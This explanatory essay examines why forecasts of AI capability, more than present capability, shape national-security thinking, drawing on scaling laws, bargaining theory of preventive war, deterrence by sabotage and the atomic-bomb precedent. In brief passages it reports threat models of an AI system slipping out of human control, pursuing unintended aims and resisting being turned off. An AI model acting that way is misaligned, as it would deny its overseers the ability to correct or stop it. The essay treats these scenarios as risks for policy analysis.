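# Why the trajectory of AI capability, more than present capability, drives national-security concern

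## What the argument says and who has made it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. A single model can write software, translate, solve mathematics problems and hold a conversation. Private companies build almost all frontier models, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States. Chinese firms trail them. Since 2022, many officials, analysts and company leaders have argued that these models matter to national security mainly because of what later versions will be able to do. They base this argument more on the trend in AI capability than on any existing weapon.

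### Scaling laws and where they might lead

A frontier model is a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small changes to these parameters until the program's outputs match a body of examples or earn a reward. Training uses computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. Researchers have found regular patterns in how performance improves with compute, which they call scaling laws.

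The usual form is a power law. If C is the compute used in training and L is the model's average error on text held back from training, then L is roughly a·C^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to measurements and b is small. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about the same fraction, so steady progress requires ten times as much compute at each step. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts the compute used to train today's largest models at more than ten billion times that used for the largest models of 2010.

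The security argument began with these curves. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei recalled measuring the trends at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. The models of 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph, but Amodei's group forecast that the trends would hold at training costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Amodei said the group first realised then that the models would probably have serious national-security implications.

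In autumn 2024, OpenAI introduced a second kind of scaling when it announced models that use extra compute to reason before they answer. Results on many hard problems improved sharply and immediately. The change also made present capability harder to define. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model fails at low reasoning effort become achievable with more compute. A test that gives a model little compute can therefore understate what it can do with more.

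Scaling laws give security planners a fairly dependable forecast of general improvement but a poor one of the particular abilities they care about. The laws predict a model's average error, not when it will become able to find a flaw in a power grid's software. Amodei conceded in the CFR interview that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. Segal likewise writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, a CFR overview, that it is difficult to estimate how and when new capabilities will emerge.

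The trend might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, which far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if the scaling laws hold, and adds that many leaders of the frontier companies believe they will but other researchers are more sceptical. Even Amodei, among the most confident of those leaders, was only "70 or 80 percent" confident in early 2025 that models would match Nobel laureates across many fields within about two to four years.

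### The argument, premise by premise

Few authors set the whole argument out in order. Put together from what its proponents have written, it runs as follows.

1. Present models have limited security value.
2. Their capability is rising quickly and will probably go on rising.
3. Defences and policies take years to put in place.
4. A rival's lead, or a newly opened vulnerability, may be hard to reverse.
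5. Therefore states should act before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

The evidence on premise 1 comes from controlled tests, records of real use and, where the question is economic strength, productivity figures. This premise goes out of date fastest. It is also less necessary than it looks, because if present models turn out to be dangerous already, the case for acting gets stronger, though it no longer depends on the trajectory. The premise is a concession to sceptics, who see nothing alarming in current models.

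Trend measurements show how fast capability has risen, and forecasts show what informed people expect. Both are relevant to premise 2, but neither can show that the rise will continue.

The evidence for premise 3 is mostly about procurement schedules and the speed of legislatures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that many current defence systems are still decades from delivery. Pruet and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. By the time the last of twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines first deploys, the science of sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. The evidence for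 the submarine programme's slow pace is much stronger than the evidence for such rapid progress in sensing.

Proponents care so much about lead time, the interval between deciding on a defence and having it, because waiting prolongs a government's exposure to the threat. If a defence takes fifteen years to field, a government that waits for a demonstration of the threat will be exposed for fifteen years, whether the threat arrives in two years or in ten. A government that starts today will be exposed for thirteen years if the threat arrives in two, and for five if it arrives in ten. On this basis Pruet and colleagues can say that whether the threat is two or ten years away matters little to the need for action, since both are short by the standards of security institutions. The difference matters more to the choice of action, because a fifteen-year programme is probably the wrong thing to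 buy if the threat is two years away.

Exposure does lasting harm only if premise 4 also holds, and premise 4 has the thinnest evidence, drawn from theory and historical analogy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect AI systems to take over most AI research at some point. In their view, progress would then depend on the quality of the AI a country already has, so the leader's margin could only widen and even a small head start would become insurmountable. No state has yet gained an insurmountable lead this way.

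Finally, the conclusion depends on weighing the harms of acting against those of waiting. "Acting" covers everything from writing contingency plans to sabotaging a rival's data centres, and an argument strong enough to justify the plans may be far too weak to justify sabotage. Some proponents acknowledge that acting early has drawbacks. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic and others settled for measures that kept options open, such as transparency rules and export controls on chips. But Amodei also notes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something of the highest strategic importance.

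### Three worries that share one argument

People who accept the argument fear different things. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish threats from rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems.

The worry about rival states is that one country's AI could automate both labour and weapons research. Hendrycks and colleagues rank superintelligence above any single weapon because they think it would speed up all later military innovation. The best-known image of this idea is Amodei's "country of geniuses". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 version, in which 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei supposed that a competent security official would call this perhaps the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

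The second worry is that small groups could gain destructive means. In the CFR interview, Amodei described a model that could lead an unskilled person through work that now takes a doctorate in virology. He estimated that without safeguards, such a model would raise the number of people able to do highly destructive things from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

In the third case, nobody intends the harm. An AI system slips out of human control, perhaps because a state cut corners to stay ahead, and the damage spreads beyond that state's borders.

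These worries depend on different facts, and the first two are in tension. A rival's lead is frightening if it lasts, while small groups become dangerous if it does not and capability spreads. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take three months on average to catch up with the frontier. Pruet and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled. If the important thresholds need far more compute than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them, but if they need little compute, small groups may reach them too. Both fears can be justified at once only if a lead of a few months is decisive, or if the level of capability that helps a terrorist is well below the level that decides a war.

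### RAND's five hard problems

One of the most widely cited statements of the argument comes from RAND, the American research organisation that did much of the early thinking on nuclear strategy. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published it as a paper in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He then listed five problems that AGI might pose.

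1. "Wonder weapons": AGI might suddenly give whoever has it first a decisive capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so complete that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace.
2. "Systemic shifts": broad adoption might alter the balance of power with no single weapon involved, by changing the contest between hiders and finders, between precision and mass, or between centralised and decentralised command.
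3. "Empowered nonexperts": AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but adds that advances in related fields are making the building easier.
4. "Artificial entities": an AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent player on the world stage, pursue aims that its designers did not intend and, in the extreme, resist attempts to turn it off.
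5. "Instability": the race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, because governments will act on what they believe about its feasibility and about their rivals' intentions.

The first two problems fall under the worry about rival states, the third under the worry about small groups, and the fourth under the worry about control. Instability relates to all three worries, and it is the purest case of concern about trajectory because it could cause damage even if AGI never arrived. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly observes that foreign governments might become extremely alarmed by powerful AI while its strategic effects are still speculative. Instability arises partly because a state that is growing stronger cannot easily bind itself not to use its future strength, which theorists call a commitment problem.

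Two problems on the list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, also call for conflicting strategies. Wonder weapons give the advantage to the country that develops them first. On systemic shifts, Mitre cites the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. A government concerned only with wonder weapons would therefore race to build them, while one concerned only with systemic shifts would focus on training and procurement. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of a later talk, Mitre stresses that progress on one problem could make another worse. Racing to build a wonder weapon, for example, seems likely to cause instability.

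The testimony calls AGI "plausible" and its pace "uncertain and hotly debated", but argues that the consequences are large enough that the government should plan for it anyway. Mitre and Predd justify this in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* by arguing that a country that dismissed the possibility of AGI would be "intellectually bankrupt" on the day it came. Mitre therefore warns against fitting a strategy to any one forecast, and asks the government to understand the technology, experiment with it and prepare for several contingencies, including a loss of control and a Chinese breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommending measures meant to avert disaster whatever course progress takes.

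Hedging of this kind is sensible, but even a strategy that is robust to every forecast has to divide up a budget. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, the interviewer Teddy Collins pointed out that a defence ministry has limited bureaucratic capacity, so time spent preparing for transformative AI is not spent putting ordinary automation to work.

### The first premise in 2026

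Premise 1 was disputed by 2025. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that existing models could guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The premise held a little longer for cyber operations. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (November 2025), which followed an OpenAI model through elite hacking contests, reported that AI competed head-to-head with top international teams but could not yet conduct a full cyber operation on its own.

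For OpenAI's February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed former officials, generals and laboratory directors, and heard many times that existing technology has the potential to reshape international security. But they judged that nobody had yet found a way to use AI output, even at enormous scale, to change the foundations of a nation's power. These claims are compatible because the first is about potential and the second is about what had happened by that date.

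Three months later, on 15 May, Mahmood wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, that the release of new models was a set of "national security events". Mahmood argued that AI systems could uncover thousands of software vulnerabilities in infrastructure thought to be secure, and that companies were therefore withholding their best models from the public. Amodei similarly argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic consequence.

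Anthropic sells such models and gains standing when governments regard them as strategic, so agreement from a think tank with no model to sell adds some support. But both base their claim about the present mainly on cyber capability. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may come not far behind. Mahmood does not know whether AI will greatly speed up weapons research in one year or in ten. So by mid-2026, proponents had dropped premise 1 for cyber operations but were still arguing from the trajectory in most other areas.

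Some critics reject premise 2, or accept it but think it matters little, because they expect progress or adoption to be slow enough for institutions to adjust. Amadori and colleagues place many of them under a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power. Others think that focusing on the future leads to neglect of the present. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, urged officials in the ChinaTalk interview to assimilate existing AI "without deferring to some uncertain future". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that unreliable models built into critical infrastructure could already lead to deadly mistakes.

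## Theory: why expected power matters before it exists

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can both foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on that result without fighting and share what they save. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), identified two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. Each may hide its true strength or resolve to get better terms, and so lead the other to miscalculate. Or they may face a commitment problem, which can start a war even when neither side is hiding anything. This second problem is the main theoretical reason for states to care about power that nobody has yet.

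A commitment problem arises when one state is growing stronger. A bargain that suits both sides today must also hold later, when the rising state can demand more. The rising state would like to promise restraint, and the declining state would like to believe it, but no higher authority can enforce the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains that both sides know the promise would be worthless once the rising state dominates.

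The declining state may therefore attack while its odds are still good, even if it does not expect to be invaded. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. One of his examples is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's, would have given it a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil from the region.

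### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, the declining state wins with probability 0.7, and the winner gets the whole prize in both periods. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1, so its expected payoff from fighting now is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

In the first period, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, it will offer just enough to keep the declining state from fighting. That amount equals what the declining state could then expect from a war, which is its new probability of winning minus 0.1.

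| Declining state's odds in period two | Most it can get from peace | What it gets from war now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no change) | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.3 |

The present balance of power is the same in every row. Only the expected balance differs, and in the last row it is bad enough to make war the better choice.

Even then, both states would gain from a deal that avoided war. The declining state could keep 0.7 of the prize in each period, for a total of 1.4, leaving 0.6 for the rising state. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, it can expect only 0.5 from fighting now. But the rising state would have no reason to keep the deal in the second period, when it has a 0.8 chance of winning and could expect 0.7 from a war instead of the 0.3 it agreed to.

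The forecast does not have to be certain. Let q be the probability that the odds fall to 0.2, and suppose they otherwise stay at 0.7. Peace is worth at most 1.6 − 0.5q, so war is the better choice once q exceeds 0.6. A government could therefore rationally start a war over a shift it thinks has nearly a 40 percent chance of not happening.

### How large a shift has to be

Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much states value the future. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². When states value the future highly, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to 0, so even a modest shift in power can be enough to cause an attack.

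That result depends on treating war as a one-off cost, which becomes negligible compared with an endless stream of prizes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumed that war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. Bargaining then breaks down when the rising side's gain in power between periods exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. For patient states, this happens when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. A shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but no shift is large enough if war destroys half of it, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

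Powell's general condition for war is also harder to meet than the one in the worked example, because it assumes the declining state gets everything that both sides save by not fighting. Under that assumption, a fall to 0.2 would leave the declining state indifferent between war and peace. How large a decline it takes to make war preferable therefore depends on how the two sides bargain, though a larger expected decline always makes war more attractive.

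Because the condition concerns the change per period, a shift spread over decades is less dangerous than the same shift in two years. This is one reason AI analysts pay attention to doubling times. Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. If a state passes up a chance to strike first, its rival gains that advantage, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Power can also shift suddenly when states bargain over a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Advanced AI chips are arguably another example, since selling them may strengthen the buyer in the next negotiation.

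The historical record supports a weaker claim than the algebra does. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Nobody could have enforced a Russian promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, and Fearon thinks such a promise was not even worth proposing. Yet German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause it alone. He also notes that a rising state can avoid the problem by giving away some of its new strength. European powers did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

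### Shifts that rivals cannot see

In these models of preventive war, power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat to attack deters the investment and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it perfectly, the investing state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the new balance of power only once it is in place. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapons programme exists.

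Because of secrecy, a state's rival can only guess at q. An innocent state may be unable to bring that guess below 0.6 by behaving well, because a guilty state would try to look innocent too.

AI projects fall somewhere between the visible and the hidden case. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives reasons to see them either way. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that AI progress cannot be counted as missiles can, because it lies in data, code and private computing clusters. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks governments can roughly estimate how much compute a rival has, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. But he adds that verifying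 what a rival does with its chips is difficult, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

Commercial demand makes a peaceful outcome even harder to reach. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace requires a government that can decide not to invest. A threat might persuade a government to cancel a secret weapons plant, but to give up frontier AI, it would have to stop its own companies from improving a product they sell to the public.

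### Lead time

Even a state that is not considering war has a reason to act on a forecast, because responses take time to prepare. Let T be the time until a threat crosses some dangerous threshold, and R the time needed to prepare a response. While T is longer than R, a government can wait and learn more. Once T is shorter than R, the response will be late even if work starts today. The last safe moment to start may therefore pass years before anyone has seen the threat work.

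For nuclear forces, R is long. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

To show how quickly T can shrink, the Los Alamos researchers imagine an analyst making forecasts in 2010 or 2015. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 percent to 32 percent. At that rate, the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold soon reached would not have come until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a speedup that hardware improvements alone would not have delivered until 2045.

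These surprises are real and large, but the researchers chose them because AI succeeded. They did not count fields where a reasonable analyst expected a breakthrough that never came, so the examples show that T can collapse but not how often it does. The paper also acknowledges that its authors knew of no AI breakthrough, as of November 2025, that could undermine American military superiority.

Because the forecast may be false, early action makes sense only if the threat is likely enough. As a simple rule, an action that would cause a loss of C and prevent a loss of H is worth taking when the probability of the threat is greater than C/H. A programme that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth starting if the threat is more than 10 percent likely. Bombing a rival's laboratories could cause nearly as great a loss as it was meant to prevent, so it would require near certainty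 that the threat was real.

But H is also a guess, and a large enough guess will justify anything. In his chapter of the 2025 volume, Fearon compares some discussion of AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can have any power that physics allows, he argues, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. A forecast can guide a budget only if it sets some limit on what the technology could do.

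C is also easy to underestimate because it includes more than money. A defence against the wrong threat uses up engineers and shipyards that the right defence will need. Rivals may also respond, since one state's sensible preparation may be the very shift in power they fear. The Los Alamos paper recommends readying many different ways to strike back, so that no single AI-enabled breakthrough could disarm the United States, but concedes that this might set off a destabilising arms race.

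Some preparations avoid this trap. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the 2025 volume, observes that backup facilities and the ability to trace a cyberattack do little to help a state threaten others. They cost money and reduce efficiency, but a government can start them on a fairly weak forecast without leading its rival to expect a worse future.

### Preventive attack on AI projects

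Analysts who apply the commitment problem to AI disagree about how dangerous the problem is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem contributes to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

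In the worked example, war beats peace only if the declining state has better than even odds today. A country that already has AGI and expects others to catch up fits this description better than a country that would be attacking a stronger opponent, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. The need for better than even odds arises partly because the example has only two periods. A government that cared enough about the distant future might gamble on much worse odds.

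Mueller separates the motive for an attack from the decision to carry it out. Expecting a rival to win the AI race may supply the motive, but leaders must also conclude that force would work without unacceptable losses, and because of deterrence they usually conclude that it would not. He worries more about attacks short of open war, which would demand less of the attacker. These could target chip factories, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them, using missiles, malware, sabotage or assassination.

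He also thinks China might not want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is approaching than on what leaders believe about it. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, but a leader who expects it next year will act on that belief. In the worked example, q is what the declining state's leaders believe, so a q of 0.7 leads to war whether or not it is correct. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims and get much more attention than the government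 does.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such beliefs could be mistaken. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count aircraft, and tests of it are imprecise, so two sides may each conclude that they are ahead. One may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it makes the commitment problem worse. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. That would remove the cause of preventive war, but probably too late to help during the race.

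### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps through covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by striking data centres. That expectation should deter states from making the bid.

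The proposal resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the threat of attack deters the investment. Like that case, it works only if rivals can see the bid in time, tell it apart from ordinary commercial development, and stop it without setting off a larger war.

Mueller questions whether states can arrange mutual vulnerability. Nuclear powers are vulnerable to each other because missile defence is extremely hard and a few warheads can do enormous damage, not because they chose to be. The American AI industry is large, spread out and full of duplicate facilities, most of which belong to private companies. Making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult physically and politically, and would conflict with the equally reasonable aim of protecting it from attack.

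The threat of sabotage is also lopsided, because the leader has more to lose. Citing a RAND commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". The leader therefore cannot deter sabotage just by threatening to do the same in return. It has to threaten something worse, which the other side may not believe. Threats of retaliation will also have little effect on an attacker that expects to stay anonymous, although an attack small enough to hide may achieve little.

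States also lack a shared sense of what such an attack would mean. The Los Alamos paper raises the questions of how escalatory it would be to strike AI infrastructure, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if their systems supported a war. States had decades to develop answers to comparable questions about nuclear deterrence. It is plausible that a frightened government might resort to sabotage, as MAIM predicts, but much less plausible that MAIM would keep two such governments at peace.

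### Fearon's nuclear objection

The argument so far assumes that AGI could change who would win a conflict between major powers. Fearon thinks this unlikely when both sides have well-protected nuclear weapons, which let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before the nuclear age it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear forces now make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk.

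To undo this, AGI would have to make possible either a strike that destroyed a rival's nuclear forces or an almost perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon adds in a footnote that if AI made submarines easy to track in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal.

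In terms of Powell's condition, secure nuclear forces keep Δ small where a state's survival is at stake, because the weaker side can still destroy the stronger side's cities. They also make d very large, and a war that would destroy more than half of what the two sides are fighting over cannot satisfy the condition. If Fearon is right, a great power has little reason to take extreme measures merely because a rival might reach AGI first. Fearon would worry more about AGI giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction.

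His argument is strong, but it covers only a nuclear state's homeland and other vital interests. Fearon accepts that early users of AGI might seize less vital territory or defeat a country without nuclear weapons, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. The argument also doesn't rule out sabotage. Malware in a data centre destroys far less than a nuclear war, so d is small, and Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response.

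Fearon's defender can always adapt, but adapting takes time, and Fearon acknowledges that delays could be important. If a warhead modification takes ten years and the new threat takes three, even a sound countermeasure would arrive seven years late. Some of the measures he suggests, such as decoys and disconnected networks, are probably much quicker to field than a new submarine, which makes them good candidates for early action.

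Leaders' beliefs about a rival can also create danger. Brundage warns that a leader who thinks a rival is about to neutralise their country's deterrent may feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough advantage in it to justify the risk. But he grants that fear of a first strike could be dangerous once an intense crisis had begun. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified fear could make states quick to strike.

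### Whether speed stabilises

If the danger comes from fear of a future shift in power, completing the shift sooner might help. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Faster development, with published test results and visible use of compute, would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

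Brundage thinks the speed itself is destabilising. The Cold War reached a rough balance only after long work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, whereas the balance in AI might change within weeks or months. Racing also encourages companies to cut corners. He notes that companies used to hold some models back for many months, but outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

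Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Even the accelerated race Kreps describes might therefore take longer than ordinary progress in Brundage's forecast. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade, sooner than Kreps assumed.

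Kreps treats uncertainty as the main cause of war, but in Fearon's model, preventive war happens partly because both sides agree about their relative power. Better information can make war more likely if it reveals that a large shift in power is coming. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Debs and Monteiro's result supports Kreps more, since it implies that visible investments need not lead to war. But in their model the threat of a preventive attack keeps the peace, so the stability she seeks might depend on something like MAIM. Her proposal also requires racing states to be open with each other, and she admits that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A faster race makes hiding more tempting. A very rapid advance might be over before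 a rival could organise an attack, but it would leave everyone else equally little time to build defences. On balance, the theory supports Brundage's position unless transparency comes first.

The two do agree on one practical step, tracking the compute that goes into advanced AI. Brundage wants states to account for most of their computing power and to shrink the remainder, which he calls "dark compute". This would not reveal a breakthrough in algorithms, but it would give rivals a firmer basis than guesswork for q. The lead-time rule applies to tracking too. Brundage points out that earlier arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation before anyone could verify them.

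## History: technologies that states acted on before they worked

In the worked example, q was the chance that power would shift. To estimate q for an untried technology, a government must forecast both whether the technology will work soon enough to matter and whether the rival is close to having it. If w is the chance that the technology works in time, and r is the chance that the rival will soon have it if it works, then q = w × r. A government that is 75 percent sure of each should put q at about 0.56, below the 0.6 at which war became the better choice.

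People who argue from history often treat the forecast that a technology will work and the forecast that a rival will soon have it as one claim. The Manhattan Project, for example, proved right the physicists who thought an atomic bomb would work, but not those who thought Germany was close to building one. The two forecasts also need different evidence, because a government can often learn whether a technology works by experimenting at home, but needs spies, satellites or the rival's cooperation to learn how far the rival has progressed.

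### Fission and the German bomb

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon saw that this might start a chain reaction and release enormous energy, but nobody had yet produced one. The following August, Einstein (1939) wrote in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* that work by Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard led him to expect uranium to become a new source of energy.

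He was more careful about weapons. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprints, he called a new type of bomb conceivable but "much less certain", and imagined one arriving in a port by boat. His evidence about Germany was thin. He knew only that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that its physicists were researching it, as the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939* summarises.

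Roosevelt received the letter in mid-October and told his generals to act. The government spent more as the physics became clearer. Its first grant, in early 1940, was $6,000. The Manhattan Project began in earnest in 1942, after British physicists had calculated that a bomb could be light enough for an aircraft to carry, and eventually cost about $2 billion. Six years after Einstein signed the letter, American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

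The forecast was right about the technology but wrong about Germany. German officials decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb. By late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies had learned that Germany was far from having one, but the Manhattan Project continued. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that he would "have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail.

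The letter was reasonable despite his regret. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a head start of some months, and if the United States had waited for proof of a German bomb, it might have been too late to build its own. But overestimating the German program cost the United States more than $2 billion, and the project it began out of fear of Germany also showed the Soviet Union that a bomb was possible.

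### The Soviet test of 1949

After Hiroshima, the atomic bomb was known to work, and American analysts had only to forecast when the Soviet Union would have one. Their forecasts became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records, notes that CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

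Analysts' main error was to conclude that a shortage of uranium ore would hold the Soviet programme back, whatever help it got from spies or captured German scientists. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own.

Analysts had evidence to the contrary. A chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied production of as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because they believed the known ore reserves could not support a project of that size. But the Soviets had been mining usable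 deposits in the Urals by 1946, Steury writes.

The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. They did not account for how much it helped the Soviets to know that a bomb would work, or for Soviet espionage, which Burr says saved a year or two.

Uranium was a scarce input that outsiders could hope to count, which is the role Brundage would give to compute. The count failed because the Soviet Union had ore that nobody in Washington knew about and could use ore that looked too poor. An analyst who judges a rival's AI programme by its chips could likewise miss some of the chips or underestimate what the rival can do with inferior ones.

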